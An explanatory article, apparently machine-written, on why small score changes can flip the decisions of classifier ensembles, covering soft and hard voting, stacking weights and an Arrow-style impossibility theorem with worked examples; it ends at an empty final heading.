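# How Small Score Changes Flip the Decisions of Classifier Ensembles

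## What is a classifier ensemble, and when does its decision jump?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It may label a photograph with a type of clothing, a loan application with "approve" or "refuse", or a computer file with a family of malicious software. Most classifiers first compute a score for every label, often an estimate of the probability that the label is correct, and then return the label with the highest score. This second step is called argmax, from "argument of the maximum".

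A classifier ensemble is a set of trained models, called members, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one decision. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two best-known examples in *Ensembles*, a chapter of the user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Both have decision trees as members. A decision tree is a chain of questions about the input, such as whether an applicant's income is above 30,000, whose answers lead to a set of scores. A random forest trains its trees separately, each on its own random sample of the data. Gradient boosting trains them in sequence, and each new tree is trained to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. Members can also be neural networks or a mixture of different kinds of models.

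### From input to label

An ensemble's decision passes through four stages: the input arrives, each member scores the labels, the rule combines those scores, and the argmax of the combined scores becomes the decision. Write $s_j(x,y)$ for the score that member $j$ gives to label $y$ for input $x$, and let there be $m$ members. Soft voting averages the scores and picks the label with the highest average:

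$$\hat{y}(x) = \underset{y}{\operatorname{argmax}} \ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j(x,y).$$

The malware classifier in *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) follows this formula with 15 members and 17 labels, one for each malware family. Each member uses its own numerical description of the file to produce a probability for each family. The classifier averages the 15 probabilities for each family and returns the family with the highest average.

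Hard voting discards most of that information because each member contributes only its top label. The label with the most votes wins. Some systems require more than a plurality. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), the formula for majority voting requires a label to win more than half the votes, and otherwise the system gives no output.

The choice between the two rules can hide inside a piece of software. Hard voting is the default setting of scikit-learn's *VotingClassifier*, a tool for combining arbitrary models. For random forests, however, scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities, whereas in the original publication each tree casts a vote. The same trees can therefore give different labels under the two versions, as a small invented case shows. Three members score a photograph of a garment:

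| | Coat | Dress | Shirt | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Coat |
| Member 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Coat |
| Member 3 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.34 | Dress |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.197 | |

Hard voting returns "coat" by two votes to one. Soft voting returns "dress" because member 3's very low score for "coat" outweighs the other two members' scores. The gap is the difference between the two highest combined scores under soft voting, or the two highest vote counts under hard voting. Here the gaps are about 0.003 and one vote.

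### Why combine models

People accept the extra computation because ensembles usually make fewer errors. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 spreadsheet-style datasets. Most kinds did best when the researchers combined several versions of one model with different settings, and ensembles that mixed different kinds did better still.

Part of the explanation is a piece of algebra that Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace to work by Krogh and Vedelsby in 1994. If $q_1, \dots, q_m$ are the members' predictions of a number $y$, and $\bar{q}$ is their average, then

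$$(\bar{q}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(q_j-y)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(q_j-\bar{q})^2.$$

The squared error of the members' average score equals the average of their squared errors minus the spread of their scores around that average. The spread is never negative, so the average score's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. If the garment is a coat, the ideal score for "coat" is 1. The members' squared errors then average 0.372, their spread is 0.012, and the squared error of the average score is 0.372 − 0.012 = 0.360.

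This guarantee covers scores but not labels. In the same case, soft voting returns the wrong label even though two of the three members have the right one. Wood and colleagues make the general point that no such additive formula holds for the error that counts wrong labels, and that whether disagreement among members helps or hurts then depends on the true labels.

Averaging also reduces variance, the amount by which predictions differ from one run to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this with o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI, on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias, the error that remains in the average prediction, did not change. Their "members" were repeated answers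 from one model, but the same arithmetic applies to separately trained models, so averaging an ensemble reduces the errors that differ between members but not the errors they share.

### Smooth averages and abrupt labels

Averaging does not magnify a small change. Suppose each member's score for a label moves by some amount $\delta_j$, and no $\delta_j$ is larger than $\eta$ in size. Then

$$\left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\delta_j\right| \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}|\delta_j| \le \eta.$$

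The average of the $m$ members' scores cannot move further than the largest change in any one score. It usually moves less, because changes in opposite directions cancel and a change in one score moves the average by only $1/m$ as much.

The argmax has no comparable bound. Suppose the photograph becomes slightly brighter and member 1 now gives 0.52 to "coat", 0.39 to "dress" and 0.09 to "shirt", while the other two members' scores stay the same. The average for "coat" rises from 0.400 to 0.407 and the average for "dress" falls from 0.403 to 0.400, so the soft-voting decision changes from "dress" to "coat". The decision jumps a third of the way through this shift, where the two labels tie and any further movement, however slight, changes the label. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2025) write in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* that an "arbitrarily small perturbation" of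 the estimated probabilities might completely change the predicted label.

The gap measures how close the decision is to a jump. If no score moves by more than $\eta$, the lead of one label over another can shrink by at most $2\eta$, so under soft voting the label cannot change as long as $\eta$ is less than half the gap. In the original table that tolerance is less than 0.002, and it shrinks to zero as the gap closes. At an exact tie, the argmax contains more than one label. *Persistent Classification* (2024) treats it as a map from scores to sets of labels, but a program that must return one label needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first on the list. This rule determines the output at the tie, but the labels on either side of it still differ.

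Under hard voting, an abrupt step comes earlier, because each member applies its own argmax before the votes are counted. If member 2's scores for "coat" and "dress" were almost equal, a tiny change could switch its vote and turn a two-to-one majority for "coat" into one for "dress". A comfortable lead in votes may therefore rest on several members that are each close to a tie. But the count cannot change unless some member's top label changes. This is not true of soft voting, where the brighter photograph changed the decision although every member's full ranking of the labels stayed the same. *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* (Kedziora, 2024) opens with a three-tree case of the same kind.

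### Why every useful classifier jumps somewhere

A single model that returns one label also has jumps, so ensembling is not the only cause. The proof needs only elementary topology.

A space is connected if you cannot split it into two separate, non-empty open parts. (A set is open if, for each point in it, all sufficiently close points are also in it.) An interval of numbers is connected, and so is the space of all images whose pixels can take any brightness between black and white. Labels, by contrast, are isolated points, with nothing between "coat" and "dress". In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) consider inputs of $n$ numbers, each between $-M$ and $M$, and set the distance between any two different labels at 1. They prove that a classifier on this space is continuous only if it gives every input the same label.

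If a classifier is continuous, a small enough change of input changes its output by less than 1. Two labels less than 1 apart are the same label, so every input has a neighbourhood in which the label stays the same. The set of all "coat" inputs is therefore open, and so is the set for each other label. If the classifier used more than one label, these sets would split the space into separate, non-empty open parts, which is impossible in a connected space.

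Another example is a gradual blend from a photograph of a coat to a photograph of a dress. The label must change abruptly somewhere along the way. Zhou and colleagues give the simplest example, with inputs between $-1$ and 1, one label for inputs up to and including 0, and another for inputs above 0. Every input except 0 has a neighbourhood where the label is constant.

One limit of this proof is that it assumes a connected input space. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether an applicant has defaulted before, has no halfway point, so a classifier can give different labels for its two values without any discontinuity. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) states that a two-label classifier with discrete output can be stable around every input only if the input space is disconnected. Digital images are also disconnected, since a file stores each brightness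 as one of finitely many values, but the label still changes between two images that differ by a single step in brightness.

The other limit is that the theorem guarantees a jump somewhere but does not establish how many real cases lie near it. The inputs at which the label changes form the decision boundary. Zhou and colleagues note that in typical applications this boundary has measure zero, which means it takes up no volume, just as a line takes up no area. An input drawn at random from a smooth distribution will almost never fall exactly on the boundary, so the number of inputs close to it is what matters in practice.

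*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) measures closeness by the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label, averaged over the data. The Lipschitz constant, a more familiar measure, bounds how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. It fails for labels because they change abruptly. The Lipschitz constant of the underlying scores is a poor substitute, because multiplying every score by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any input's label or margin.

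Jumps alone are therefore no reason to fault an ensemble. The useful questions are where combining the members puts the boundary, how many cases lie close to it, and whether a change in any member's ranking explains a change in the joint decision.

### Four kinds of small change

Whether a change counts as "small" depends on what is changing. Researchers study changes to four different things, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

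The most direct cause of a jump is a change in the scores. The input and the list of labels stay fixed while the members' scores change, perhaps because an engineer has updated the models. The gap is in the same units as the change, so the two can be compared directly.

When the input changes, the trained members stay the same but score a slightly different case, such as the same garment in a different light or an applicant who earns a little more. How far the scores move depends on how steep the members' scoring functions are near that input. Decision trees give constant scores over whole regions of inputs and then step to a new value, so their scores may jump even before the argmax is applied. Kedziora points out that two nearly identical inputs can receive different decisions even when the members' scoring functions are smooth.

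A change in the training data affects a decision indirectly, through the retrained model. Soloff and colleagues remove one example from the data, train again, and check the result for the same test case. Output stability, which they formalize as "tail stability", means that the scores barely move after such a removal. Their term "selection stability" means that the chosen labels stay compatible. Output stability does not guarantee selection stability, so the decision for an applicant near a tie could depend on whether one other person's record was in the training data.

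A change in the list of available labels need not alter any score. Kedziora's example is an online shop that drops products from its catalogue and, to save money, keeps using the old recommendation model without retraining it. If the shop averages the existing scores and takes the highest, removing a product that was not going to win cannot affect the winner. Under hard voting, it can, depending on what happens to the removed label's votes. Suppose four members vote for "coat", three for "dress" and two for "shirt", and both "shirt" voters have "dress" as their next-highest label. If the shop removes "shirt" and ignores its two votes, "coat" still wins by four to three. If those two members vote again among the remaining labels, "dress" wins by five to four. Removing a label cannot be made arbitrarily small, but it counts as a small change here because the removed label was not going to win.

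## How can an ensemble change its decision when none of its members does?

Soft voting adds up the margins by which each member scores one label above another, while a member's ranking shows only which label scores higher. If a member's margin shrinks but doesn't disappear, its ranking stays the same, but the total may now favor the other label. Hard voting and learned weights lead to similar reversals in different ways.

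### Three trees

Kedziora's example has three decision trees, three classes and two similar inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Trees 2 and 3 each give the same scores to both inputs. Tree 1's score for class 2 rises from 0.34 for $x_1$ to 0.36 for $x_2$, and its score for class 3 falls by the same amount.

| Input | Class | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4000 |
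| $x_1$ | 2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3967 |
| $x_1$ | 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.2033 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4000 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.4033 |
| $x_2$ | 3 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.1967 |

Soft voting picks class 1 for $x_1$ and class 2 for $x_2$, even though each tree ranks the classes in the same order for both inputs. Trees 1 and 2 rank them 1, 2, 3, and tree 3 ranks them 2, 1, 3.

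To see why, subtract each tree's score for class 2 from its score for class 1. A positive difference means that the tree puts class 1 ahead. The sums over the three trees are

$$x_1:\quad 0.06 + 0.05 - 0.10 = 0.01,$$
$$x_2:\quad 0.04 + 0.05 - 0.10 = -0.01.$$

The order in which a tree ranks the two classes determines only the sign of its score difference, but the ensemble's decision depends on the sum of these differences, and so also on their sizes. For $x_1$, trees 1 and 2 together favour class 1 by 0.11, slightly more than the 0.10 by which tree 3 favours class 2. For $x_2$, they favour class 1 by only 0.09, so the ensemble chooses class 2.

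If tree 1's score for class 1 stays at 0.40, the two averages tie when its score for class 2 reaches 0.35. Tree 1 ranks class 2 first only when that score passes 0.40. Between those two values, the ensemble returns class 2 although two of its three trees still rank class 1 first.

An ensemble can change its decision while every member keeps its own only if the members disagree about the two labels. If every member's score difference is positive, the sum is positive whatever the sizes of the differences. Three members have eight possible combinations of signs. Two are unanimous, and in each of the other six the sum can be positive or negative, depending on the sizes. With ten members, this is true of 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations, though in most real cases one label may still be far ahead.

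Hard voting ignores the sizes of the differences and picks class 1 for both inputs, by two votes to one.

### Two labels are enough

Kedziora's general theorem concerns problems with three or more labels, but soft voting can reverse a decision in this way with only two. Take three members that score a loan application for "approve", with the rest of each member's probability going to "refuse":

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Soft voting | Hard voting |
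|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.507 | Approve | Refuse |
| After | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.497 | Refuse | Refuse |

Member 1's score stays above 0.5 and the other two stay below it, but the average crosses 0.5. At first, member 1's score is high enough to keep the average above 0.5, which means approval, because the other two are only slightly below. After a drop of 0.03, the average falls below 0.5.

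With two labels, hard voting cannot produce this result, because a member that switches its vote also reverses its ranking of the labels.

### Seven members and a third label

A third label removes that protection, because a member can switch its vote without touching its order of the two labels that matter. Consider seven members and the labels A, B and C:

| Members | Ranking before | Ranking after |
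|---|---|---|
| Three | A first | A first |
| Two | B first | B first |
| Two | C, then B, then A | B, then C, then A |
| Votes for A, B and C | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 4, 0 |

A wins the original vote with three votes out of seven, against two each for B and C. Then the two members that ranked C first move B just above C, and B wins by four to three. No member has reversed its order of A and B, because the two that changed their votes already ranked B above A.

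The score change that causes this can be arbitrarily small. If each of those two members gives 0.401 to C, 0.400 to B and 0.199 to A, a shift of 0.001 from C to B is enough. Some member must still change its top label, but it can switch to the new winner from a label that wins neither before nor after the change.

If only one of the two members moves B above C, the vote is three for A, three for B and one for C. In a tie, scikit-learn's *VotingClassifier* chooses the label that comes first in sorted order, which here is A. If the names of A and B were swapped, the class now called B would win the tie, and one member's tiny change would be enough to change the ensemble's decision.

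*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* uses a stricter rule that avoids the direct switch. The rule returns a label only when more than half the members vote for it, so it gives no output at 3–2–2 and returns B once B has four votes. Under this rule, the output can change from A to B only if at least one member has moved B above A. More than half the members ranked A first before the change and more than half rank B first after it, so at least one member belongs to both majorities. The drawback is that the system gives no answer when no label has more than half the votes.

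### Removing a label that was not going to win

If C drops out of the original 3–2–2 vote, the winner depends on what happens to its two votes, as it did with the votes for "shirt". A wins three to two if the program discards them, but B wins four to three if all seven members vote again. Research on elections, such as *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024), uses the term "spoiler effect" for a change of winner after a losing candidate leaves the race.

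In Kedziora's formula for hard voting, each member votes for its top label from the full list, and only the final choice is limited to the labels that remain. Votes for a removed label are discarded, so removing a losing label never changes the winner. In *A Normative Examination of Ensemble Learning Algorithms*, Pennock, Maynard-Reid and colleagues (2000) let the members vote again after a label was removed, and they found a reversal in an ensemble trained on real data.

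In one experiment, 21 small neural networks were trained on daily closing prices of the Dow Jones stock index, with three labels, "up", "down" and "same". The networks differed only in the size of their middle layer and in the random elements of their training. For 14 July 1999, eight networks voted "down", seven "up" and six "same", so "down" won. Without "same", "up" won by twelve to nine, because five of the six networks that had voted "same" ranked "up" second. Although "same" came last in the three-way vote, it would have beaten "up" by eleven to ten and "down" by twelve to nine in two-way votes.

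On another test day, 23 April 1999, three of the networks each ranked a different label first. If "same" is removed, "up" beats "down" by two to one. By the same margin, "down" beats "same" if "up" is removed, and "same" beats "up" if "down" is removed. The choice of which label to remove therefore determines which of the other two wins. Pennock and colleagues offer these days as proof that such reversals occur in practice, not as an estimate of how often they occur among the 187 test days.

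In the seven-member case, voting again without C makes the contest between A and B steadier. B wins four to three both before and after the two members swap B and C, so A wins the full vote only because C is present. Discarding the votes for C has the opposite effect. Before the swap, A still leads without C, three to two, but after the swap B wins four to three.

### Learned weights

Soft voting usually gives every member the same weight. Stacking, short for stacked generalization, instead trains another model to combine the members' outputs. In *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, Ting and Witten (2011) stacked a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a naive Bayes classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier scores an input by the labels of similar training examples, and the naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent once the label is known.

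They split the training data into ten parts, trained the members on nine of them and recorded the members' scores on the tenth. They repeated this for each part, so that every training example had scores from members that had not been trained on it. They then fitted a linear regression to those scores and the true labels to find a weight for each member.

Learned weights help most when the members differ greatly in quality. On the Vowel dataset, the naive Bayes member was wrong in 51.0% of cases and the nearest-neighbour member in 2.6%. Majority voting among the three members had an error rate of 13.0%, while stacking had one of 2.5%. The regression used in stacking had put nearly all the weight on the nearest-neighbour member, so the ensemble's decision mostly followed that member's and was unlikely to change unless that member's decision did.

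When every member has one positive weight, the ensemble works like soft voting, except that it multiplies each difference by the member's weight before summing. Changing the weights can therefore also change the decision. For Kedziora's input $x_1$, equal weights give a sum of 0.01 in favour of class 1. If retraining raises tree 3's weight from 1 to 1.2, the sum becomes $0.11 - 0.12 = -0.01$, and the ensemble switches to class 2 without any change in the trees' scores.

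Negative weights have a stranger effect. Let two members put A ahead of B, by 0.02 and 0.10, and let their weights be 1 and $-0.5$. Then

$$1 \times 0.02 + (-0.5) \times 0.10 = -0.03,$$

and the ensemble returns B, the label that both members rank lower. A jump can also run in the wrong direction. Hold member 1's lead for A at 0.02 and let member 2's lead for A grow from 0.03 to 0.05. The total falls from 0.005 to $-0.005$, so the ensemble abandons A just as member 2's support for A increases.

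A negative weight can reduce error. Suppose member 2 always makes the same error as member 1, but twice as large. Then doubling member 1's value and subtracting member 2's cancels the error exactly. These weights, 2 and $-1$, choose the same label as 1 and $-0.5$, because only their ratio matters. In the example above, the corrected difference is $2 \times 0.02 - 0.10 = -0.06$, so under this assumption B is the better label and both members are wrong.

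*Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) shows when the best combination of two measurements of one quantity gives the less accurate one a negative weight. If their typical errors are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, with $\sigma_1$ the smaller, this happens once the correlation between the errors exceeds $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. If one typical error is twice the other, the threshold is a correlation of 0.5. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) also reports that negative weights are likely when forecasts are highly correlated and the weights are unrestricted. Ensemble members that learn the same task from the same data can easily have errors correlated enough for negative weights.

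Ting and Witten's regression did learn negative weights. On Led24, an artificial dataset with ten labels, it gave the decision tree a weight of $-0.42$ for label 2, $-0.33$ for label 4 and $-0.37$ for label 5. When they allowed only weights of zero or more, the error rate was 31.3% instead of 31.4%. Across all ten of their datasets, the restriction never changed the error rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. They recommend the restriction because it makes each member's contribution easier to interpret.

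The statistician Leo Breiman had earlier settled on the same restriction for predicting numbers. According to *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (2023), he argued that nonnegative weights that add up to one keep the combined prediction between the members' lowest and highest predictions. That bound applies to one number at a time, but a classifier compares the combined scores of several labels.

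Ting and Witten's regression learns separate weights for each label, so it can override a unanimous ranking even when negative weights are excluded. On Led24, the three members' weights were 0.46, 0.65 and 0 for label 1, and 0, 0 and 0.68 for label 8. If all three members give label 8 a score of 0.50 and label 1 a score of 0.40, the combined score is $0.68 \times 0.50 = 0.34$ for label 8 and $(0.46 + 0.65) \times 0.40 = 0.44$ for label 1. Label 1 wins although every member ranks label 8 higher. Making each label's weights add up to one would prevent this result, but label-specific weights could still override a unanimous ranking when the members' scores differ. Kedziora's simpler scheme gives each member one positive weight for all labels, so it always respects unanimous rankings.

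### Where the score changes come from

Kedziora names retraining the members and giving them a different input as two sources of small score changes. Retraining can produce the exact numbers in the three-tree example. An input follows a tree's chain of questions to an end point, called a leaf. In Kedziora's formula, the tree's score for a class is the share of the training examples in that leaf that belong to the class. If tree 1's leaf holds 50 examples, with 20 in class 1, 17 in class 2 and 13 in class 3, the scores are 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26, as for $x_1$.

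Suppose someone discovers that one of the 13 examples has the wrong label and moves it to class 2. If the retrained tree has the same splits as before, its scores become 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, as for $x_2$. If the other two trees' scores stay the same, correcting this one label changes the ensemble's decision even though the input is unchanged.

In a random forest, the other trees' scores may well stay the same, because each tree's random sample leaves out about 37% of the training records, as Ting and Witten note. Two independent samples therefore have a chance of about $0.37^2$, or 14%, of both missing a given record. Even if a tree did learn from the record, the record may be in a leaf that the input does not reach.

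Scores can also change when the data stay the same. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained neural networks 100 times on the same 500 simulated cases and changed only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. For cases with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of predictions spanned about 11 percentage points for a network with one hidden layer and 14 for a network with two. Overall accuracy hardly varied from run to run, so these differences could not be seen from accuracy alone.

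In the loan example, a drop of just over two percentage points in member 1's score is enough to reverse the decision. But Miller and Blume studied single models, and when a whole ensemble is retrained, some of the changes in its members' scores will cancel out. Some kinds of model also don't vary in this way. When Miller and Blume fitted logistic regression, a simpler model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, with a method that uses no randomness, it gave identical predictions each time.

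A large change in score may not change the decision if the score is far from the threshold. Miller and Blume also used records from GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attacks in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. They set the decision threshold near a predicted risk of 7%. The networks' predictions varied most for patients at much higher risk, but even widely spread predictions for a patient often fell on the same side of the threshold.

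The members can also stay fixed while the input changes. Kedziora's $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be two inputs that take different branches at one of tree 1's splits but reach the same leaves in trees 2 and 3. Members with smooth scores can produce the same effect. Suppose that as an applicant's debts rise, member 1's score for "approve" falls gradually from 0.62 to 0.59 while the other two members' scores stay at 0.45. The average reaches 0.5 when member 1's score reaches 0.60. Two applicants with slightly different debts, one on each side of that point, receive different decisions from the same ensemble, although each member alone would give both the same decision.

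## Can any way of combining classifiers rule this out?

Two trivial rules can, but neither benefits from having several members. One copies a fixed member, so the ensemble never changes its choice between two labels unless that member does. The other returns "coat" for every input, so the ensemble's choice never changes.

Kedziora proved a negative result in 2024 for rules that use several members. If there are three or more labels and no single member decides everything, then for some scores the ensemble will do at least one of three things: overrule a preference that all its members share, change its choice between two labels when no member has reversed its order of them, or change its choice when a losing label is removed.

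### The four conditions

Let $z$ be a complete table of scores, where $z_j(a)$ is the score that member $j$ gives to label $a$. Let $C(L,z)$ be the set of labels that the ensemble chooses from a list $L$. This set may contain several tied labels but is never empty. It must also include any label on the list that no other label beats in a two-way choice.

The condition that no single model decides everything excludes any member $j$ for which, whatever the labels $a$ and $b$ and whatever the other members' scores,

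$$z_j(a)>z_j(b)\ \Rightarrow\ C(\{a,b\},z)=\{a\}.$$

One member may still win most disagreements, as the nearest-neighbour classifier did in Ting and Witten's stacking experiment, as long as it does not win them all.

Unanimity requires the ensemble to choose $a$ over $b$ if every member scores $a$ higher:

$$z_j(a)>z_j(b)\ \text{for every } j\ \Rightarrow\ C(\{a,b\},z)=\{a\}.$$

Insertion/deletion consistency compares a list $L_2$ with a shorter list $L_1$ made by removing some of its labels. If at least one label chosen from $L_2$ is still on $L_1$, then

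$$C(L_1,z)=L_1\cap C(L_2,z).$$

When some labels are removed, any winners that remain still win, and no other label joins them. Kedziora borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a Pakistani who is world champion in some game must also be the champion of Pakistan.

Model choice reversal compares two tables of scores, $z$ and $z'$. If the ensemble chooses only $a$ from the pair under $z$, but $b$ wins or ties under $z'$, then at least one member $j$ must have made the same switch:

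$$z_j(a)>z_j(b)\quad\text{and}\quad z'_j(a)<z'_j(b).$$

The theorem also assumes that every member is an "unconstrained learner", meaning its scores can rank the labels in any order. The combination rule must give an answer for every combination of scores the members can produce.

Kedziora counts orders with exact ties among these. Taken literally, unanimity and model choice reversal then contradict each other even with two labels. Suppose every member scores $a$ above $b$, so the ensemble chooses $a$, and then every member's scores for the two become equal. No member now scores $b$ higher, so model choice reversal prevents the ensemble from choosing $b$. The same argument, starting from members that all score $b$ higher, rules out $a$, but the ensemble must choose a label. The theorem becomes interesting when no member ever gives two labels exactly the same score, and the proof works in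 that case too.

### How one member ends up deciding everything

The proof assumes that a rule meets unanimity, insertion/deletion consistency and model choice reversal, and derives that a single member must decide everything.

The first step is to show that the ensemble's two-way choices are transitive. Suppose "coat" wins or ties against "dress", and "dress" wins or ties against "shirt". If the ensemble's choice from all three includes "shirt", consistency means that it also includes "dress", because "dress" does not lose to "shirt". If it includes "dress", it also includes "coat" for the same reason. The choice must include at least one label, so it always includes "coat". By consistency again, "coat" wins or ties against "shirt".

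Model choice reversal then implies that the ensemble's choice between two labels depends only on how each member ranks them, not on the sizes of the scores. If every member ranks the two labels in the same order under two tables of scores, the ensemble must make the same choice between them under both.

Suppose every member ranks "coat" above "dress", so the ensemble chooses "coat". The members then switch to the opposite order one at a time. Once all have switched, unanimity makes the ensemble choose "dress". The first member whose switch lets "dress" win or tie is the critical model, $k$.

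Two patterns of rankings, each listed from highest score to lowest, show how much power $k$ has:

| | Members before $k$ | Member $k$ | Members after $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | Dress, shirt, coat | Coat, dress, shirt | Coat, dress, shirt |
| Pattern 2 | Dress and shirt in either order, then coat | Dress, coat, shirt | Coat, then dress and shirt in either order |

In pattern 1, the members rank "coat" and "dress" as they did just before $k$ switched, so "coat" beats "dress". Every member ranks "dress" above "shirt", so "dress" beats "shirt". By transitivity, "coat" beats "shirt".

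In pattern 2, the members rank "coat" and "dress" as they did just after $k$ switched, so "dress" wins or ties against "coat". Each member ranks "coat" and "shirt" in the same order as in pattern 1, so "coat" still beats "shirt". By transitivity, "dress" beats "shirt". Every member except $k$ can rank "dress" and "shirt" in either order, so the ensemble puts "dress" above "shirt" whenever $k$ does.

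This power extends to other pairs. Suppose every member ranks "coat" above "dress", and $k$ ranks "dress" above "shirt". Then the ensemble ranks "coat" above "dress" by unanimity and "dress" above "shirt" because $k$ decides that pair, so it ranks "coat" above "shirt". The other members may rank "coat" and "shirt" in either order, so $k$ decides that pair as well. Repeating the argument shows that $k$ alone decides every pair in both directions.

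### A theorem from voting

The argument comes from the theory of elections. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one group ranking can meet four conditions at once. As Maskin (2024) states them in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the method must work for every set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, not let one voter dictate the result, and rank any two candidates based only on how voters rank those two. This last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

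In Kedziora's theorem, ensemble members correspond to voters and labels to candidates. Classifiers supply scores rather than the rankings that Arrow's voters supply, but model choice reversal removes this difference. The 2024 paper mainly adds the treatment of removed labels and the question of which scores a set of trained models can produce.

Pennock and colleagues had already applied Arrow's result to ensembles in 2000, in a different way. In their version, independence lets the choice between two labels depend on the sizes of the members' scores for those labels. A further condition, scale invariance, stops the sizes from affecting the choice. It requires the result to stay the same when all of a member's scores are multiplied by a positive number or increased or decreased by a constant, even if these numbers differ between members.

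If a member gives "coat" 0.7 and "dress" 0.5, subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.2 turns these scores into 1 and 0. Similar rescaling turns any two unequal scores into 1 and 0, preserving only their order, so the impossibility applies again.

The 2000 paper also covers rules that use the sizes of score differences. Suppose a rule must still ignore constants added to one member's scores, but must ignore multiplication only when all members' scores are multiplied by the same factor. Score differences are then comparable across members. With three or more labels, every rule that meets this weaker condition, along with independence and unanimity, follows a weighted average of the members' scores, with no negative weights. Soft voting is therefore close to the only option for anyone who accepts those conditions and wants to use the strength of each member's preference.

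An ensemble can also lose its members' agreement in a way that neither theorem covers, when its answer depends on a feature that every member treats as irrelevant. Pennock and colleagues construct a case with three members in which some features of the input are unknown. Whatever the value of one known feature, the members give the first of two labels probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. Their majority vote nevertheless picks that label with probability 0.5 for one value of the known feature and 0.75 for the other, because that value changes how the members' votes overlap across the possible values of the unknown features.

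### Why two labels are different

With two labels there is only one pair to rank, so cycles are impossible and a critical model has no other pair to extend its power to. Majority voting therefore meets all four conditions, because a member that changes its vote also reverses its ranking. Soft voting still violates model choice reversal, as in the loan example.

Kenneth May's 1952 theorem explains why majority voting is the natural choice here. As Maskin describes it, majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to support. Pennock and colleagues extended the result from votes to scores by adding scale invariance. Many other election methods differ from majority rule only when there are more than two candidates. *Voting with Random Classifiers* tested four voting rules on ensembles, all of which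 reduce to majority voting when there are two classes, according to its 2019 analysis.

Positive response, one of the conditions that single out majority voting, requires that when the two labels tie, any gain for one of them makes it the sole winner. Any rule that meets this condition therefore has a decision jump at every tie.

### Which methods break which conditions

Any three of the four conditions can be met if the fourth is dropped. Copying one member violates only the condition that no single model decides everything. Using the same order of labels whatever the scores violates unanimity. Pairwise majority, in which members vote on each pair of labels separately, violates consistency, and soft voting violates the condition of model choice reversal.

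| Rule, with three or more labels | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Copying one member | No single model decides everything |
| Fixed order of labels | Unanimity |
| Pairwise majority | Insertion/deletion consistency, if there is a cycle |
| Soft voting with positive weights | Model choice reversal |
| Hard voting, original votes kept | Model choice reversal, and sometimes unanimity |
| Hard voting, new vote after a removal | Insertion/deletion consistency |
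| Stacking with positive weights | Model choice reversal |
| Stacking with some positive and some negative weights | Unanimity and model choice reversal |
| Stacking with one positive weight and the rest zero | No single model decides everything |

Hard voting appears twice because the condition it fails depends on what the program does with votes for a removed label. If the program keeps the original votes, as in Kedziora's formula, hard voting satisfies consistency but fails model choice reversal, as in the seven-member vote.

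If the members vote again, each two-way choice is a new majority vote, and its result can change only if a member reverses its own order of the two labels. Model choice reversal then holds for two-way choices, but consistency fails, as it did for the stock-market networks when "same" dropped out. On that day, this version of hard voting also did not meet the definition of $C$, because no other label beat "same" in a two-way vote and yet it did not choose "same".

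Kedziora states that hard voting with the original votes satisfies unanimity, but it can fail to when a label is removed. Suppose every member ranks "coat" first, "dress" second and "shirt" third, and someone removes "coat". "Dress" and "shirt" then tie with no votes, although every member prefers "dress". Maskin notes the same exception for elections and sets it aside as a small qualification. It may matter more for an online shop that removes its most popular products but keeps an old model.

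The theorem does not cover rules that can return no label, such as the traffic-sign system that needs more than half the votes, because $C$ must always return a label. It also does not cover rules that pick a label or a member at random, because $C$ is a fixed function of the scores.

### How often do violations occur?

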